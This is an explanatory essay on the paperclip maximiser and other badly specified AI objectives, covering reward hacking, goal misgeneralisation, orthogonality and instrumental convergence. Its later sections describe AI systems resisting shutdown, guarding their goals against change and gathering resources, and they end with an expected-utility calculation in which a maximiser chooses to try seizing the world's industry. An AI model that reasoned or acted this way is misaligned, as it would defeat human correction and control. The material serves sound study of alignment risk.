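# The paperclip maximiser and the wireheading of human pleasure centres: two classic scenarios of a badly specified AI objective

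## Giving a machine an objective, and getting it wrong

The paperclip maximiser and the wireheading of human pleasure centres are two thought experiments about artificial intelligence. In the first, a machine told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. In the second, a machine told to make people happy stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. Philosophers and AI researchers have used both for more than two decades to illustrate specification failure, in which a system causes harm by pursuing the objective people stated instead of the one they intended. This can happen even when the machine works correctly and nobody intends harm.

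### Objectives, proxies and maximisers

An objective is whatever people build, train or tell a system to achieve. It may be a goal in plain words, a score in a game, or a reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, designers write a reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this function as a rule that gives the agent (the system taking the actions) the value of every combination of state and action.

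Many machines have no objective of their own. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, but the machine only runs a procedure that they expect to work most of the time. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba smears it round the living room. The damage is limited because the Roomba doesn't search for more effective ways to spread the mess. When a system does have an objective, either the system or the training process that produces it searches for whatever scores well, so a mistake in the objective misdirects the whole search.

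People can rarely measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as smiles for happiness or exam marks for understanding. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, pairs it with the near-identical Campbell's law and gives examples from education and science: teachers drill pupils for the test at the expense of understanding, and researchers judged by how many papers they publish put out redundant or half-finished ones. Exam marks may track understanding quite well until someone has a reason to raise them in some other way.

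A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent uses it to prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. Suppose the controller of a bottle factory has a utility function equal to the number of bottles made. Plan A yields 1,000 bottles for certain. Plan B has a 60 per cent chance of 2,000 and a 40 per cent chance of none, so its expected utility is 1,200. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it picks B, and it would drop B for any plan with an expected utility of 1,201. No number of bottles is high enough for it to stop preferring more. The function has no term for sales, so the choice doesn't depend on whether anyone will buy the bottles.

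Adding a term for sales would help, but the controller would then need terms for the warehouse, the workers and the river behind the factory. Heylighen works through the much smaller problem of choosing a product in a shop. Price, safety, sustainability, looks and reliability all count, and the list keeps growing. Even a buyer who stopped at 24 criteria would have to score each option on every one and decide how to combine the scores, and people apply many of their criteria without being aware of them. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write a complete utility function for open-ended decisions in the real world. The worry about specification requires only the weaker claim that designers leave things out in practice. One can accept this problem and still reject much of what others have concluded from it. Heylighen, for example, is sceptical of the catastrophe scenarios and argues in the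 same paper that language models have no drive of their own to dominate people.

Employers face a version of the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to what economists call an incomplete contract, one that does not state the intended behaviour for every contingency. Nearly all contracts between people are incomplete, but they work tolerably because law and shared custom fill the gaps. A foreman told to make as many bottles as possible would stop when the warehouse was full. The bottle controller has only its reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want research on machines that could use law and custom to interpret an instruction, as people do.

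### Two places where the error can enter

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) splits the problem of aligning a machine with its makers' intentions into an outer and an inner part. Outer misalignment means that people give the system the wrong objective. Inner misalignment means that training leaves the system with a different goal from the one they gave it.

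The stock example of outer misalignment is a boat in a video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) later used the case to show how awarding points along the way can change which policy is optimal. Circling earned more points than racing, so a better learning algorithm would only have made the agent better at circling.

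The usual example of inner misalignment is an agent trained to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The reward correctly specified what they wanted, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar case two years earlier, in which an agent trained on mazes with only red doors heads for red objects when placed in a maze with blue doors.

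The coin result has held up, with some qualifications. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a successful replication. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, a gap that may reflect only better dodging. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by a different method went back for the coin in the same situation. The error is also easy to reduce, at least in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels reduced it greatly, though someone has to notice beforehand which two things always go together in training.

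It is less clear that the CoinRun agent has a "goal" in any strong sense. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through options and ranks them against an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser by this definition. The coin experiments are evidence about the agent's behaviour, and it would behave the same way if it had only learned a set of habits that amount to moving right.

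Both classic scenarios, as people usually tell them, are stories of outer misalignment, in which the machine pursues exactly the objective it received. Some writers treat this as the whole problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes conflict between a person and a machine to the impossibility of specifying an objective completely and correctly, reasoning that the machine has no values beyond the ones people program. That view is hard to reconcile with CoinRun, since nobody programmed "go right". In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count both kinds of error as misalignment, and that broader usage fits the experiments better.

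### What it costs to leave something out

An incomplete objective can be harmless or ruinous. Suppose a machine divides a budget of 100 units between two things people value, x and y, but its proxy objective counts only x. It moves from an even split to 90/10 and then to 100/0.

| Split (x/y) | Proxy (x) | True value if x × y | True value if √x + √y | True value if x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50 | 2,500 | 14.1 | 100 |
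| 90/10 | 90 | 900 | 12.6 | 100 |
| 100/0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The proxy doubles in every case. If x and y are like food and water, each useless without the other, multiplication is a fair model and the machine destroys everything of value. If they are two good things with diminishing returns, the sum of the square roots fits better, and people lose a little under a third of the value. If they are perfect substitutes, people lose nothing. So anyone who argues that the result will be a catastrophe because the objective leaves something out needs a further premise about how the things people value combine.

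A badly specified objective may do little harm at first. In the multiplication case, a first move from 50/50 to 60/40 raises the proxy by a fifth and lowers true value by only 4 per cent, from 2,500 to 2,400. Someone who checked the machine's work at that stage would see a large gain on the measure and hardly any damage.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this kind of example into a theorem. Their world has any number of attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. A resource constraint limits how much of everything the world can hold, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. A robot steadily improves a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. They first prove that if the robot's improvements settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If a missing attribute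 were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since a floor may be quite comfortable. Their second theorem, the main one, gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit, so that however low a level of utility one names, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes people below it. It has two conditions:

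- For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The lower the level of utility one names, the lower its floor has to be.

The first condition typically holds where returns diminish, so that each further unit of a plentiful thing adds less for the resources it takes. It fails for the plain sum in the table because, without floors, x could rise and y could fall for ever while the total stayed at 100. The second condition explains why the square-root case stops at 10. In that case y cannot go below zero, which limits the damage. For the theorem to support a story of unlimited ruin, something people care about must be able to get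 far worse than it is now. Human survival and freedom from suffering are plausible candidates, but mathematics cannot prove that they qualify.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system, the software that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally to their limit, each reaches about 7.1, the other two drop to zero, and the total is about 14.1. Along the way, utility rises, levels off and then falls. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is in practice.

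The same model yields two remedies. The robot could hold every attribute outside the proxy constant, so that gains on the proxy are real gains, but designers would then have to protect a long list of things they have failed to write down. Or people could revise the proxy at regular intervals to include whatever they currently care about most. This second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and leaves them able to change its objective.

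### From Midas to the prompt

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made the point about speed long before the theorem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he considered machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. With such a machine, he wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A poorly stated purpose matters less where people can still see what is happening and stop it.

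Wiener's bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt making bottles that nobody will buy before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A grimmer example, which predates the boat in the lagoon by decades, shows a proxy objective in a learning system. A machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

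Wiener illustrated the general moral with tales of magic that grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after machinery kills his son. King Midas, whom Wiener did not use, has since become the favourite example. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and in the version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell retell, he starved because his food turned to gold too. In Ovid's version, the wish could still be revoked, and the god let Midas wash the gift away in a river. Heylighen credits the phrase "King Midas problem" to a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but it had appeared in the title of Conn's article by December 2016.

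The Midas comparison is still current. On 5 December 2026 Live Science ran an extract from *God AI*, by the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh. In the extract, *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) considers what might happen when somebody gives an advanced AI a poorly thought-out prompt. Wiener had in mind a purpose that engineers build into a machine, whereas any user can write a prompt. According to a review in The Point (2026), Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime, but also accuses the technology's boosters of overrating intelligence and playing down power. His criticism about power affects how far the Midas story applies to AI, because Midas's wish did harm only once he had the power to turn things to gold, and the damage a machine with a faulty objective can do also depends on the power it has.

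## Where the paperclip maximiser came from

The power in the paperclip story comes from superintelligence, rather than from a god as in the Midas story. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, defined a superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in almost every field, from science to dealing with other people. The chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify, since it was good at only one thing. The two people with a claim to the paperclip maximiser are Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They have drawn different lessons from the example, so the argument over who thought of it first has become mixed up with an argument over what it means.

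### Two texts from 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote about hostile AI to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. He wrote that such machines would disturb him less if he thought they would have any of the qualities under discussion except for "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that people find this goal stupid only because they judge it with a full human moral architecture. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not present them as a new idea. Elsewhere in the thread he gave a more technical example of a machine that could be superhumanly effective and hostile without being sentient. This was AIXI-tl, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with limited computing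 time.

Bostrom's paper became public that summer. He presented it at a conference on systems research and cybernetics in Baden-Baden, Germany, which ran from 28 July to 2 August. The paper is absent from an archived copy of his homepage from 29 July but appears in one from 5 August. Yudkowsky's message therefore predates the paper by nearly five months.

It is still unclear who had the idea first. Conferences usually ask for papers months ahead, so Bostrom probably wrote his in the first half of 2003, and he may have begun it in 2002. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, places both men among the Extropians and says Yudkowsky often corresponded with him. Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's online texts on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. It would be quite a coincidence if two correspondents had independently chosen paperclips within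 a few months of each other. Either could have got the idea from the other in a private email, or both could have got it from a third person.

The writer Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky on a podcast whether the thought experiment originated with Bostrom. According to the transcript, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"* (2018), Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. His evidence was that somebody had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began and found that he was the first to write "paperclips" there. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message. As he remembered it, the message described losing control of an AI whose utility function turned out to be satisfied most efficiently by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The message of March 2003 doesn't mention molecules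 or loss of control, so he evidently had another one in mind, which nobody is known to have found.

An earlier mention may still turn up. One search of the archives of Extropians and SL4, a second mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded in 2000, found no paperclips before March 2003. But that search dated the first SL4 discussion of them to June 2004, and so missed an SL4 email of 15 February 2004, headed *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, in which Yudkowsky (2004) was already using a "paperclip optimization process" as a familiar example. His correspondent, Keith Henson, had suggested that the machine might start thinking about what paperclips are for, then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied that none of this would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Henson's machine makes paperclips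 as a way to hold papers together, whereas Yudkowsky's has no further goal that a report cover could serve better.

### What Bostrom's paper contains

Bostrom described the paper as a "cartoonish sketch", and the paperclips take up two sentences of it. The first is in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. It might be the last invention people ever need to make, it might follow human-level AI within days, and it would be easy to copy. It also need not have humanlike motives, and Bostrom gives two examples. One superintelligence has the top goal of serving humanity and feels no desire to revolt, which counts against the expectation that an intelligent machine would resent its masters as a slave would. The other has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to alter that goal, which counts against the expectation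 that it would come to care about what people care about. At this point Bostrom claims only that such machines are possible, an idea he later named the orthogonality thesis.

The second sentence presents the possibility as a risk. Near the end of the paper, Bostrom considers how people might fail to give a superintelligence the goal of philanthropy. Its creators might decide to have it serve only a select group, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing its goal system and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It would then start turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

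Bostrom does not explain what the mistake was, but nobody in his paper asks for paperclips. The programmers mean well, they try and fail to give the system the goal of philanthropy, and there is no paperclip company. Later versions of the story have largely replaced this one. Ough, for instance, writes that Bostrom imagined a system with the task of improving the output of a paperclip factory, and then quotes the line about manufacturing facilities from Bostrom's paper, which doesn't mention any such task.

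The next sentence in Bostrom's paper has had far less attention, though the failure it describes may be harder to guard against. A mistake in the goal system could also lead a superintelligence to create a world that people might now judge desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing are irreversibly lost. Anyone who saw a plan to cover the planet in paperclip factories in advance would reject it, but people might approve the plan for a false utopia because it leaves out something they forgot to value or did not know they needed. Asking them to check the machine's proposals would then offer little protection.

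Bostrom gives no example of a false utopia, but earlier in the paper he lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, including fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation. A world in which a machine keeps people permanently content would be an obvious example of a false utopia. It would also be hard to reverse from the inside, because its inhabitants would be satisfied with it.

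At the end of the paper, Bostrom concludes that the way to minimise overall risk seems to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasons that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face the risk anyway. Superintelligence could then help to prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence.

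Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk if it comes first, and a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk. The chance of survival is then 80 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 72 per cent (90 per cent of 80 per cent) if nanotechnology does, so haste is better. But if designers used the delay to halve the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, waiting would give an 81 per cent chance of survival (90 per cent of 90 per cent), which is slightly better. The argument for haste therefore holds only if extra time would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom's condition of "great care" makes this difficulty harder to see, because care takes time and so may require the delay he argues against.

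### Who asked for paperclips?

Bostrom told the story differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that manages production in a factory is given the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. This is the version most people know, and it is a story of outer misalignment. The designer Frank Lantz turned it into the browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), in which the player is an AI that starts by making paperclips one click at a time and ends by converting all the matter in the universe into paperclips.

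Yudkowsky regards the factory as a distortion. In the MIRI transcript he recalls that the example began as a reply to someone who asked what right people have to constrain beings smarter than themselves, since whatever such beings created would surely be worthwhile. He sympathised with the sentiment but thought it rested on a factual mistake about what happens when people make a random AI much bigger. He feared that the AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip.

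He has two objections to the factory version. He argues that the first general-purpose AI will come from a research laboratory that is trying to build one, rather than wake up by itself in a factory, and that the people in that laboratory will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He thinks they will find it technically difficult to get an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and carry it out in the world. If they fail, the machine will pursue something else, which the paperclips stand for. In an exchange on Twitter in October 2022, he called the lesson people usually draw from the example "false and not valuable".

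Yudkowsky has also given a longer account of how this could happen. Researchers try to teach an AI something modest, perhaps only to follow orders safely. The AI consists of neural networks, and nobody can read its preferences directly. It seems to learn the lesson, but it has actually acquired a model of people good enough to predict which behaviour earns the reward. The researchers patch the misbehaviour they notice, miss some that is subtler, and keep making the system more powerful. The criterion it finally maximises grew out of some accident of training, such as a counter that tracked reward on a computer chip. The molecular structure that best satisfies that criterion per gram of matter might be shaped roughly like a paperclip.

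This is inner misalignment. The CoinRun agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin is a mild case, because its mistaken goal, if it had one, was closely related to the reward. Yudkowsky's account requires a much larger gap between what the researchers rewarded and what the machine ends up pursuing, and CoinRun offers no evidence that the gap would be so large.

The two readings call for different remedies. If the danger is a badly chosen objective, people can reduce it by choosing a better one, or by checking what a proposed objective would reward before they use it. If the danger lies in what training does to a good objective, a better choice won't help much. The reward in CoinRun, for example, was already correct. Researchers would instead need ways to find out what goal a system has learned, or to train it to learn the right one.

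### How well the record fits Yudkowsky's account

The messages found from 2003 and 2004 support only part of what Yudkowsky remembers. The point of the March 2003 message is that intelligence need not bring human values with it. This fits his recollection of the argument he was answering, but the message contains no explanation of where the machine's goal came from. In February 2004 he advised Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips should not build a paperclip optimisation process. That sounds more like a warning about the choice of objective than about training gone wrong.

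Yudkowsky used an image similar to the tiny shapes in the same period. In May 2003 he was arguing on SL4 with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, about an AI that would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. In a reply headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI's objective. Yudkowsky added that the AI would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins. So he was already thinking about objectives that a machine could satisfy most easily with vast numbers of small, worthless objects. But the mannequins result from a faulty measure of happiness that people chose, not from a random goal.

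These texts also predate the distinction between "outer" and "inner" alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues set out only in 2019, so it can be applied to them only loosely. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in "designing its goal system" could cover a wrong objective or a failure to install the right one. The surviving evidence for the molecular version is Yudkowsky's memory of what he meant, recorded fifteen years later. The factory version is not in either of the 2003 texts.

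### Why paperclips, and why tiny ones

There are two explanations for the choice of paperclips, and each suits a different reading of the scenario. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on the online forum Yudkowsky founded for discussing reasoning and AI, explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that paperclips seem to pose little danger and carry little emotional weight. A story about an AI told to cure cancer or win a war would start arguments about whether the goal was worth the risk. Paperclips avoid those arguments, which is useful if the aim is to show that a harmless-sounding instruction can end in disaster.

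In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky gives a different reason for choosing paperclips: he wanted something worthless even from a "very cosmopolitan perspective". He accepts that a superintelligence might create things that would baffle people at first but that they would value highly if they understood them. He doesn't think any amount of understanding would make people value paperclips in this way. His argument is aimed at the person who trusted smarter beings to produce something worthwhile, and it applies equally if nobody ever asked for paperclips.

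The objects would be tiny because a maximiser's score depends on how many it makes. Suppose its utility function gives one point for every object of a certain shape. If a steel paperclip one thousandth the usual length, with the same proportions, still counts, it takes a billionth of the steel, so the same supply of metal yields a billion times as many points. The machine would keep shrinking the object until anything smaller no longer counted. Yudkowsky calls the result a "molecular squiggle", which avoids the association with stationery.

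He has since said that the small size is a guess and that his argument doesn't depend on it, since giant squiggles of nickel the size of a solar system would be just as worthless. Asked in an online discussion how likely tiny squiggles were, he offered odds of about one to three, meaning that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them. He admitted that he had never considered the question before and that the figure could be out by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Applied to the odds, an error of two orders of magnitude gives a range from about 0.3 per cent to 97 per cent.

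### The rewriting of the wiki

LessWrong's old entry credited the thought experiment to Bostrom. The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that editors later changed this account in stages. They renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" and replaced paperclips in the definition with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". They credited the idea first to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's message on the Extropians list. They also added a historical note, at first asserting as fact that the original lesson had been about inner misalignment and that many people had misunderstood it. A later editor made the note more cautious, and it now reports what Yudkowsky "has since stated" about the intended lesson.

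The current text dates from April 2023 and also appears on the Alignment Forum as *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The editors removed a sentence about a machine of roughly human intelligence that might earn money to buy paperclips, which would make little sense for molecular squiggles. But they kept an older passage explaining that an AI whose utility function is to maximise paperclips "will do exactly that", along with Bostrom's phrase about manufacturing facilities.

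Several readers objected. One argued that the two names belong to different ideas, and that a phrase's origin does not determine what it means now. Another complained that the change had relabelled old posts whose writers had meant the paperclip story in its usual sense. Readers also found the squiggle maximiser less well supported than the paperclip maximiser. The paperclip maximiser is a teaching example that nobody offers as a forecast, but the squiggle maximiser is closer to a theory about what a misaligned superintelligence would do, and one reader asked where anyone had argued for it.

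The objectors have the stronger case. Even if Yudkowsky's memory is accurate, people have for many years used "paperclip maximiser" to mean an AI with a badly chosen objective, and they still need a name for that problem. Its lesson is also true. The boat circled the lagoon collecting points because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Yudkowsky is right, though, that no serious laboratory would tell a superintelligence to make paperclips. One participant in the discussion pointed out that anyone who made such a crude mistake would be more likely to choose an objective that sounded good, such as happiness.

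## The argument from paperclips to catastrophe

Whoever asks for the paperclips, and even if nobody does, the story still has to get from a machine with a pointless goal to the ruin of humanity. In a 2014 essay for the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the philosopher John Danaher laid out the steps of Bostrom's argument. Applied to paperclips, they come to four premises:

1. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making paperclips.
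2. Resources, survival and an unchanged goal help with almost any final goal, so the machine would seek them.
3. The machine becomes able to overcome human resistance.
4. People consist of things the machine can use, or depend on such things to live.

If all four premises are true, the machine has a reason to take what people need and the power to do it. The premises about goals and about resources are easy to defend in a weak form, but the argument for catastrophe depends on stronger versions. Much of the dispute is over whether anyone has established those stronger versions.

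### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) are drawn as orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph, almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any end, so this skill doesn't determine what the end will be. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

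Philosophers disagree about whether a belief about what is good can move anyone to act without an accompanying desire. David Hume thought it couldn't, which would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any moral belief, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. That may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is enough to make a machine dangerous.

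The argument so far concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a shift from claiming that a hostile AI is possible to exaggerating how likely one is. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The paperclip story only requires the machine to be possible, since it supposes that the machine exists, but a forecast requires some reason to expect such a machine.

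A different objection, in Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), is that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities and more, to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, so a machine that outdid people at everything should be able to do the same.

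If the machine instead has only instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon ask why it would be a threat. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could think this couldn't also think that some things matter more than Go. They accept that a machine with purely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that this would have anything to do with superintelligence.

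The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and asks what standard it would use. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It still has its old goal while it decides, so it picks whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the old one. Häggström's exception is a machine captured by a more powerful AI, which threatens to smash it and every paperclip the captor comes across unless it takes up ecosystem preservation. The machine gives up its goal because the captor promises, in return, to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, so obeying leads to more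 paperclips.

Häggström argues that the Go machine could consider even thoughts that seem closed to it, such as the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility. It would reject that proposition as false, because its utility function counts the killing only by its effect on the number of games won. To change its mind, it would need a standard of value independent of its goal. For that, Häggström says, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers contest every part of this. Häggström doubts it too, but admits that his own reasoning is a little circular, since it assumes that such a mind can have a stable final goal.

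Even a machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might still kill everyone. If the truth were that only total pleasure matters, the machine would have reason to replace human brains with matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between the two extremes, in which the goals of reflective machines might drift towards one of several stable end points. Designers would then need to start a machine off close to a good end point.

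Häggström has the stronger argument about maximisers, because a maximiser by definition ranks every action by its present utility function, including the action of changing that function. It is less clear that a trained machine would be a maximiser. Bostrom observes that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. A machine that learned its goals in training, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, could be in much the same position.

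### What almost any goal requires

The second premise goes back to the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. By "drives" he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract them. When he presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, his example was a chess-playing robot, which he warned would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess unless it was designed very carefully (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). If people switch the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own values it should stop them. It also has a reason to take extra computers and energy, because they would improve its play. And it should protect its utility function, because a future version with some other goal would neglect chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic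 AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about the off switch, while adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

Omohundro also expected advanced machines to become maximisers, because of a theorem from economics. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising some expected utility can lose resources and get nothing for them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up petrol on every leg. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that repairing inconsistencies takes effort and that an agent may sensibly leave them alone if it doesn't expect to meet anybody clever enough to exploit them.

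Bostrom turned the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five instrumental goals: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He claims that achieving them would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The case for resources depends heavily on how easy they are to obtain. Once a superintelligence without rivals can build a space probe that copies itself, a single launch gives it access to much of the observable universe, so even a slight use for more matter would justify the effort. A machine that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to build defences, or computers to plan how best to run the planet.

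He also acknowledges cases where the thesis fails. An agent might change its own goal to become a more trustworthy trading partner, or delete part of the goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. An agent without efficient technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and one that arrives late may find that equally powerful competitors have taken everything.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject one item on the list, goal preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor can leave medical school without being instrumentally irrational, because she no longer has the goal the degree would have served. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a paperclip maximiser would still resist a change to its goal. It compares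 plans before any change takes place, and a plan that ends with it no longer pursuing paperclips scores badly by its current goal.

### A choice between two plans

Even if something would be useful to an agent, trying to get it may not be worthwhile, because the attempt may fail. Suppose a paperclip machine has two plans. The safe plan is to run its factory and make a billion (10⁹) paperclips. The other is to try to seize control of the world's industry. If it succeeds, it makes 10³⁰ paperclips, which at a gram each would weigh about half as much as Jupiter. If it fails, people shut it down before it has made any. Let p be the probability of success.

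Suppose first that the machine's utility is linear, so that each paperclip adds as much as the one before. The safe plan has an expected utility of 10⁹, and the seizure has p × 10³⁰. The seizure therefore has the higher expected utility if p exceeds 10⁻²¹, or one in a billion trillion. No plausible safeguard could make the odds that poor, so the machine would choose the seizure over a billion certain paperclips even if it were almost sure to fail.

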